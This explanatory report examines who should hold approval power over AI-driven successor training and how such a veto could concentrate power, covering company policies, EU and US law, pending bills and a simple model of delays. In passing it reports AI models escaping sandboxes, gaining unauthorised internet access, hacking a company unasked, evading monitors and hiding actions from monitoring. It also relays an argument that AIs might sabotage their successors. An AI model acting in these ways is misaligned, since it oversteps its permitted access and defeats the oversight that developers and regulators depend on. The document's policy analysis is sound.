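# Approval power over self-improving AI and the risk of concentrated power

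## What is being approved, and who decides today?

Successor training is the training of a new AI model meant to replace or surpass its developer's current best one. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, do it at the frontier, which means at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Until a few years ago, human researchers did nearly all the work. AI systems now do a growing share, and the companies are preparing for AI-driven successor training, in which AI does much or all of the research, engineering and evaluation behind the next model.

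If AI models help build stronger models, which then help build still stronger ones, they could improve faster than people can supervise them. Company heads, legislators and researchers have therefore proposed requiring approval before the next round goes ahead. Approval authority is the recognised power to permit, refuse or attach conditions to a training run, and the approving body is whoever holds that power, such as an official, a company board, an agency or a court. For now, AI companies approve their own training. An approving body could stop a dangerous run, but it would also hold a veto over the world's most advanced AI, and people who agree that some check is necessary disagree about whom to trust with that veto.

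### How a frontier model is made, and where AI does the work

An AI developer's staff first do a long stretch of research, trying ideas on small models to find out which are worth the computing power, or compute, of a full training run. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem. Software or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then tests the model, uses it inside the company and usually sells access to it.

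AI can help at each of these steps. It can write training code, run the small experiments, build the practice tasks and grade the answers. Recursive self-improvement is a compounding loop in which each improved model goes on to improve its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes it as likely to happen through many accumulating gains rather than a single breakthrough. That makes approval harder, because a gradual process has no obvious moment to stop and ask for it.

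The most detailed outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own index of scores on standard tests, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI, but called that figure highly uncertain. Researchers at Anthropic still use the models mainly as assistants,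 though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

These numbers are uncertain. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at around twelve times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic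 co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but outsiders who want to know how close AI-driven successor training is must still rely on one evaluator, which the company invited.

OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to do so, according to company safety documentation quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety policy, "High" meant roughly that the model helped as much as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. According to the same documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and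 in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Any approving body that relied on tests would face the same problem.

Neither company claims to have removed people from the AI development process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human intervention but could become able to "in the near future". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

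### Four points at which someone could require permission

"Approving a model" can mean at least four different decisions, and they come at different times.

1. **Starting a run.** The developer commits chips, data and staff to a new model. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the approver has to judge the plan, the security of the site and the behaviour of earlier models. Anthropic took a decision of this kind when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not gone far enough by then.
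2. **Scaling a run up.** A developer can give a run more compute than it first planned, or add a long phase of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. By now there is something to test. An approver could let the run continue up to a fixed amount of compute, or only for as long as the test results stay below a danger line.
3. **Internal deployment for research.** Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, defines internal deployment as a developer making a model available for use within its own organisation. The use that matters most here is building the next model. Anthropic has adopted a small rule at this point: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.
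4. **Public release.** The developer sells access or publishes the weights. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay reliably within the scope and authorisation users had given it. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts.

Release is the most visible of the four and the easiest to police, but controlling release alone puts almost no limit on successor training. Suppose a government can veto only releases. A developer could train model A and keep it in-house, use A to build B, use B to build C, and ask for permission only when it wants to sell C. By then, it would have completed two rounds of successor training without anyone outside having a say.

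Anthropic's recent history comes close to this. The speed-up that METR measured came from unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had earlier made GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The practice may also spread. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had settled on either course for its next generation, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays their accounts. A release veto would, if anything, push them toward keeping models in-house, since it would make a model harder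 to sell but no harder to use internally.

A veto over release would indirectly restrain training to some extent, because training is expensive and a developer that cannot sell its models must find the money elsewhere. But this pressure works slowly, and a company with patient investors or government backing could train several generations of models before running short of money.

### Who decides inside the companies

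Executives make all four decisions, under safety policies that their own companies wrote and can rewrite. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a safety committee of the board oversees the result. Under versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and informed the board.

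Those earlier versions contained something close to a rule for refusing permission. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this limit on itself in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and one that stops alone falls behind while the rest carry on.

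The company also judges whether it has reached its own limits. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR on the assessment of Anthropic. After reading it, she wrote that the company seemed to have already passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, but nobody is obliged to act on her view.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are the clearest examples of a developer imposing a block on itself. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* ties the decision to the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging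 Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) later reported that the pause halted, for two weeks, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and that the largest planned run did not start until 28 August.

On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it did so after a research model still in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. News agencies at the time gave a different trigger. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, and reported that OpenAI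 expected to need more pauses. Both sets of incidents happened, but it is hard to tell from outside which weighed more in the decision.

OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and cut the environments off from the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the halt. OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits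 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

So the same organisation ordered the stop, set the conditions for a restart and certified that it had met them. Still, the pauses seem to have been more than symbolic. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A voluntary pause lasts as long as executives are willing to accept that disadvantage. OpenAI has since made its internal procedure more formal. It now asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe,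 throughout training. It has also built a control that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop research models from producing output.

Anthropic's delay has drawn harsher criticism because outsiders can check so little of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to proceed. The same critic concedes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already mentioned a delay, and believes that something did move. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's intentions), security and safety, so Anthropic also decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing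 to pace the frontier*, objects that two weeks per generation is far too little to matter if self-improvement takes off.

### What governments can require

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, those able to perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet that threshold. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

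Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are substantial, but they let the Commission intervene rather than approve models in advance. A provider may have to notify the Commission about a large model before training ends, but the Act does not require the provider to wait for a response.

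Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. It may, because the Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service", which includes supply for a provider's own use in the Union, and to systems whose output is used there. But the Act exempts models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to design the next one could plausibly invoke both exemptions. The code of practice that accompanies the Act does list the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters were aware of the problem.

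In the United States, the binding rules come from the states and work mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report how they assessed a new frontier model's catastrophic risks before releasing it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise to pause has some legal force if it is in the framework. However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the change with a justification. It can also keep stricter promises in a separate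 document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law, including the $500 million revenue threshold that Lawfare describes. It requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's law is similar and adds outside audits. Unlike disclosure alone, an audit can establish whether a company did what it said it would do, but an auditor has no power to block a training run. Anthropic, which supported several of these state laws, argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

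No federal or state statute in the US requires developers to get permission before training a model. Bills that would create a permit have not become law. President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, although it intervened in 2026 over access to particular models. Amodei's essay of 30 November asks Congress for such a law. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's framework would require developers to assess risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block either step as well as commercial release.

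## Why would the power to approve successor training matter so much?

A law like the one Amodei proposes would let a regulator hold up a training run for months. Such a delay would hurt a frontier developer more than it would hurt companies in most industries, because the developer's product is also one of its research tools. A drug company that waits six months for approval loses six months of sales, but the wait doesn't make its chemists any worse at finding the next drug. A frontier developer that waits has to do its research with an older model, while its rivals may be using a newer one.

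The argument that an approving body would hold unusual power starts from this difference:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research.
2. A developer that may not train its next model loses the waiting time and also the research that the model would have done.
3. If its rivals carry on, it falls behind, and the faster AI improves, the further behind a given delay leaves it.
4. Whoever sets the delays therefore has great influence over who leads.
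5. The more that wealth, military strength and political influence come to depend on having the best AI, the more this influence is worth.

Approval would then be a chokepoint, a step that every competitor must pass and cannot easily avoid, so whoever controls it can control them. A blocked developer may lose customers as well as research time, which strengthens that control. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a more capable model brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data for the next one, and that this loop is already running inside AI companies. The nine economists also warn that, if AI progress accelerated sharply, small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power. Political elites might also gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture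 institutions.

### Blocking, choosing and bargaining

An approver can use its authority in three ways, with quite different effects on competition.

The approver can block every company it oversees. This slows frontier development and leaves those companies in the same order, but it changes their position relative to developers the approver cannot reach, such as a foreign company or a secret government project. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a new model works on its successors would work this way, as long as nobody could grant exceptions.

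Whoever holds the approval power can choose which developers proceed. This gives the most direct control over developers' relative positions, and it does not require a formal refusal. An official can ask one company for another round of tests while approving its rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to build controls into AI chips, explains that rule-makers cannot easily exert arbitrary power over a particular company when the same rules apply to everyone, but can single one out when enforcement is discretionary. The proposal also gives a legitimate reason for wanting that discretion, which is that a developer may do something dangerous that its chips cannot detect.

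An approver can also demand something in return for permission, such as early access to the new model, information about how the company built it, or changes to how the model behaves. A developer that cares only about its position would agree to anything that harms that position less than the delay would, so an approver can demand more as AI progress speeds up. Safety regulation exists to make many of these demands. An approver has to see test results, and it may be right to insist that a model refuse to help with weapons. But an official could use the same bargaining position to ask for answers that favour the governing party or, at worst, for a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in the model to serve a particular person or group.

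Bargaining is also the hardest of these uses to detect, because a developer that gives in to the body's demands gets its approval, and no refusal is recorded. A body could extract a great deal from developers while approving every application it received.

### An illustrative model of delay

An approver could hold one developer back while a rival carries on. If AI capability doubles every T months, a delay of D months would leave that developer behind by a factor of 2^(D/T).

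Now suppose the rival's methods leak after L months. Once the ban ends, the delayed developer can start from what its rival knew L months earlier instead of repeating all the work. The lasting gap is then 2^(min(D, L)/T), where min(D, L) is the smaller of D and L. Leaks help much less while the ban lasts, because the developer still needs permission to train a model with the leaked methods.

| Months for capability to double (T) | Gap after a six-month delay, no leaks | Gap if methods leak after four months |
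|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8x | 2x |
| 2 | 8x | 4x |
| 1 | 64x | 16x |

How far a developer falls behind depends more on the speed of progress than on leaks. A developer that benefits from leaks is further behind with a one-month doubling time than a developer without leaks is with a four-month doubling time.

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured T for capability in general. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, is a rough substitute. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, while the compute developers use for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling every three to three and a half months. At that pace, a six-month delay would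 leave a gap of 3.5x to 3.9x. The estimates rest mostly on data from before 2025, so the current pace may well be different.

A gap of 64x may also matter less in practice than it sounds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about 1,000 times more effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, 64x is about 60% of such a jump and 2.8x is about 15%. So at roughly today's pace, a six-month delay might leave a company with a noticeable but ordinary product disadvantage. However, the leader could use part of its advantage to run many more copies of its model as researchers, which would matter more than the difference in quality between the companies' chatbots.

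The formula holds the doubling time T constant, so the delayed developer stays behind by the same factor after the ban ends. If progress keeps accelerating, the factor grows, because the same six months contain more doublings. In the table, a developer that stays six months behind goes from 2.8x to 64x behind as the doubling time falls from four months to one, even if the approver never refuses it again. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the same argument about national economies, where an early lead keeps widening if growth itself speeds up. If progress slows instead, the gap closes as the leader runs out of improvements to make.

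The approver has real power only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, developers have few ways around the approval step, the approver can enforce a refusal, and the leading developer's methods leak slowly.

### How strong is the feedback?

Davidson and colleagues expect feedback to begin earliest in software, because AI companies can automate their own research without building anything physical. Progress would then keep accelerating if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the quality of AI software, because each doubling of quality would come sooner than the last. Their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of quality for each doubling of effort, just above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration. That figure deliberately leaves out human obstacles such as regulation, and an approval requirement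 would be one of them.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out a similar threshold and checked it against recent data. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration, without more people or chips, if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. The economists set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

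They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points on the index, and staff the company surveyed reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower than 9%, but they also think it is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

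METR's later finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with a strengthening loop, but it does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Whether it has may matter less for the approver's power than it seems. If development goes twice as fast, T halves, and in the illustrative model that alone increases the gap caused by a six-month delay from 2.8x to 8x. An approver could therefore gain a great deal of power well before anything like a runaway process begins. With self-sustaining acceleration, the gap would also keep growing after the delay ended.

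*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold differently, as a "recursive reproduction number". The name recalls the number epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow. A research system crosses the threshold when a small gain in AI research ability adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. This depends on the whole system, including people, computers and testing procedures, and not on a model reaching some level of intelligence. An approving body that looked only at a model's test scores could miss the moment when its approval became more valuable.

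Several bottlenecks could keep the feedback weak. Research may need more experiments than the available chips can run, or more good data than anyone has. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress may be concentrated in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics. A leading developer might then be far ahead in those fields and only slightly ahead elsewhere.

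Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticises the usual growth models for assuming that more researchers always help by the same proportion. A million AI researchers would often repeat one another's work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If the methods for dividing up research improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate once without causing endless acceleration. In the delay model, T would shorten and then stay constant, so each delay would matter more, but the gap would not widen on its own.

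*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is already fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. In this simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years. This is consistent with the 9% estimate, which describes a period when people still did much of the work, but it suggests how much could change as they do less of it.

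All of this assumes that AI systems will cooperate in building their successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that highly capable ones might not. Like people now, an AI system with its own goals could not be sure that a more capable successor would share them. Giving the successor the same training objective would not guarantee that it did, because AI systems often learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the objective during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, a system rewarded for opening chests learned to value collecting keys, and it kept collecting them even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

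Salib reasons that it is easier to recognise this danger than to improve an AI model, and easier to improve one than to align it. AI systems able to improve themselves would therefore hold off until they had solved alignment, and if they had a say, progress would level off at around human ability. AI models already do a growing share of the work on their successors, but this is weak evidence against Salib's argument, which concerns systems that act on their own goals and explicitly excludes tools that people direct. If he is right about later systems, they would hold a kind of veto themselves, because he suggests that they might spoil data or plant bugs to stop people from improving AI. An official approver could still refuse a training run, but its permission might no longer be enough for the run to succeed.

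### Can a developer find a way around?

The approver's power also depends on what a developer can do without permission. The most obvious substitute for training a new model is improving the old one. In their 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, but note that improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. A company that could not start a large run would probably move its staff and chips to such improvements. The approver would then lose much of its influence if it controlled only new pretraining runs, but would keep more if it also controlled long phases of reinforcement learning.

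A blocked company could also rent a rival's model and use it for research, which would limit the damage as long as the best models were available to rent. If the leading companies keep their best models in-house, as some of their employees say they are considering, a blocked company would lose this option and a refusal would hurt it more.

The number of developers also matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies that would get preferential, and perhaps eventually exclusive, access to the most advanced chips. It estimates that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It concedes that this would concentrate power, but adds that rising costs are already doing so, since few organisations can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Having fewer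 developers makes the approver's job easier and each of its decisions more important, but it also gives each developer more bargaining power. An approver that depends on one company for the country's best AI may find it hard to refuse that company's requests.

A national approver has no direct control over developers abroad. How much this matters depends on what drives progress. If better software is enough to accelerate progress, Davidson and colleagues expect the acceleration to begin in the United States, with power concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An American approving body would then be in a very strong position. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their semiconductor companies. If it needs many more chip factories and robots, China and the Gulf states may play a large part, and no single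 country's permission would be decisive.

### Can the approver enforce a refusal?

A refusal to approve training has little force if a company can ignore it. In the United States, the main obstacle to making a refusal binding has so far been the lack of a statute, although the Constitution might also cause difficulties. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a system of government approval for training would be legally and constitutionally sound, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on this.

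Chips could make a refusal to approve training much harder to evade. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes AI chips that would take part in a very large training run only if they held a valid cryptographic licence, a digital permit that the chip can check but the user cannot forge. One country's government, or several bodies acting together, could issue the licences, perhaps after an audit. If the issuer made each licence expire after a set time, it could stop a developer just by declining to renew.

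Expiring licences would shift power toward the approver because training would stop if officials did nothing. An official who wanted to hurt a company could let its application sit, whereas an ordinary ban requires officials to act, give reasons and perhaps defend themselves in court. The scheme is still a proposal, however, and chips already in use without licence controls would keep working.

The pauses at OpenAI in August and September 2026 were easy to carry out because the people who ordered them also ran the computers. To enforce a pause, an outside body would need the company's cooperation, inspectors inside the data centres or controls in the hardware. Town councils and residents' groups already have something like a slow veto over compute, although they cannot use it to stop a particular training run. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects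 in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### How quickly do methods leak?

Even an enforceable refusal has much less lasting effect if the blocked company can soon learn what its rivals have discovered. Discoveries spread when researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their work, and spies steal some of what remains unpublished. Developers evidently worry about this spread, since Anthropic gave it as the reason for its redactions of METR's findings.

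It is less clear whether leaks would keep pace with AI-driven research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes the view that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. The commenter argues that ordinary leaking and spying happen at a human pace and would not become 100 times faster just because research did. The right-hand column of the table shows that if leaks always take four months, the gap they leave grows from 2x to 16x as the doubling time shrinks.

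Automation could slow leaks further by closing one of the main channels. Trammell observes that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave a company to start a competitor. But automation may also speed up espionage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unasked, and a government or company could probably use such agents to steal research on a large scale. The commenter's argument is plausible for gossip and job changes but weaker for hacking.

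One way to estimate L is to count the months from the release of a leading closed model until an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches it. But the open model's developer may have discovered the methods independently, in which case the lag is poor evidence about leaks. Counting from release also leaves out the time the company spends using the model internally beforehand, which was six months for GPT-4. If an equally good open model appeared four months after such a release, the real lag would be ten months, and in the delay model a ten-month lag would not make a six-month refusal any less damaging.

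## Which approving bodies have been proposed, and how much power would each hold?

Proposals for controlling frontier training range from licensing by a government department to review by outside evaluators who could only report on it. Each body's power would depend on whether developers have to wait for approval, who decides which models need it, and what happens if the body doesn't respond.

### A department that licenses advanced AI

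Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of "advanced" AI. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and decide who may resume development.

Published accounts of the bill differ on how early a developer would need permission. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a stronger rule, under which companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models at all. The weaker rule would give the approving body a veto only over release, which would do little to limit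 the training of successor models in-house. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes a permit to work on advanced AI, so the stronger reading is probably right.

According to Wilkins, the secretary heading the department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology improves. Developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centres and computer systems. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate, and some of the people responsible could go to prison for up to 20 years.

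A president needs the Senate's consent to appoint cabinet secretaries but not to dismiss them. A president who disliked the threshold could therefore replace the secretary who sets it. The department would also have a board of AI experts, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives the board only an advisory role.

The ban also leaves much to interpretation. The one-page summary, dated 3 September, covered any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed it. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the ban as covering AI that exceeds human performance across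 most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. Someone would still have to decide which domains to count.

According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Taken literally, that would forbid AI-driven successor training, so the secretary would have no power to approve it. But depending on how broadly an official interpreted "deceive humans", the ban could cover most of today's frontier models, since many of them have misled people in tests, or almost none. Companies would therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with that official.

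The pause would last until the department was running and had set its rules, and the sponsors' summary gives no deadline for either. A secretary opposed to frontier AI could keep the pause going by not finishing the rules, while one who favoured the industry could end it quickly with weak ones.

The sponsors mainly argue that the companies have broken their own promises. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each pledged to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour the pledge. OpenAI's pauses in August and September count against that claim, although the September pause came after the announcement. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles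 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI. Their exchange concerns how much beneficial AI the country would lose and does not address whether one secretary should hold so much discretion.

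### Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give officials much less control. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

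The programme would test systems for signs that they might escape control or deceive their operators, then send the developer a formal report with recommended safeguards. The bill does not require systems to pass these tests. Developers are legally required only to take part and supply information, so one could release a model even after a very poor report. The bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the bar on deployment would not cover internal use.

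The Energy Secretary would still have some leverage, because the bill does not explain when a developer has done enough to count as participating. An official could argue that participation includes finishing the tests, and then prolong them. Repeated requests for more material could also cause delay. A company that stopped waiting would risk the daily fine, which adds up to at least $365 million a year. A firm with tens of billions in revenue could afford that minimum, but the bill sets no maximum.

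According to CongressDocket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the secretary can change that definition only through a rule that Congress approves. This limits official discretion much more than the Sanders–Casar bill does, but it makes the threshold slow to update. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to about a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. The largest models would probably still exceed it, but equally capable ones from developers slightly behind the frontier might not.

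The bill would also give the Energy Secretary 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### A board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, starts from a different premise, that the US government has already brought the development of human-level AI into a single project. She asks how to make such a project safer but does not argue for creating one. Of these proposals, hers describes an approving body in the most detail.

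Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power over the project. Staff would have to bring the board a safety case at a series of checkpoints:

1. before pretraining begins;
2. after pretraining, before later training such as fine-tuning;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, with approval possible for some purposes and not others;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

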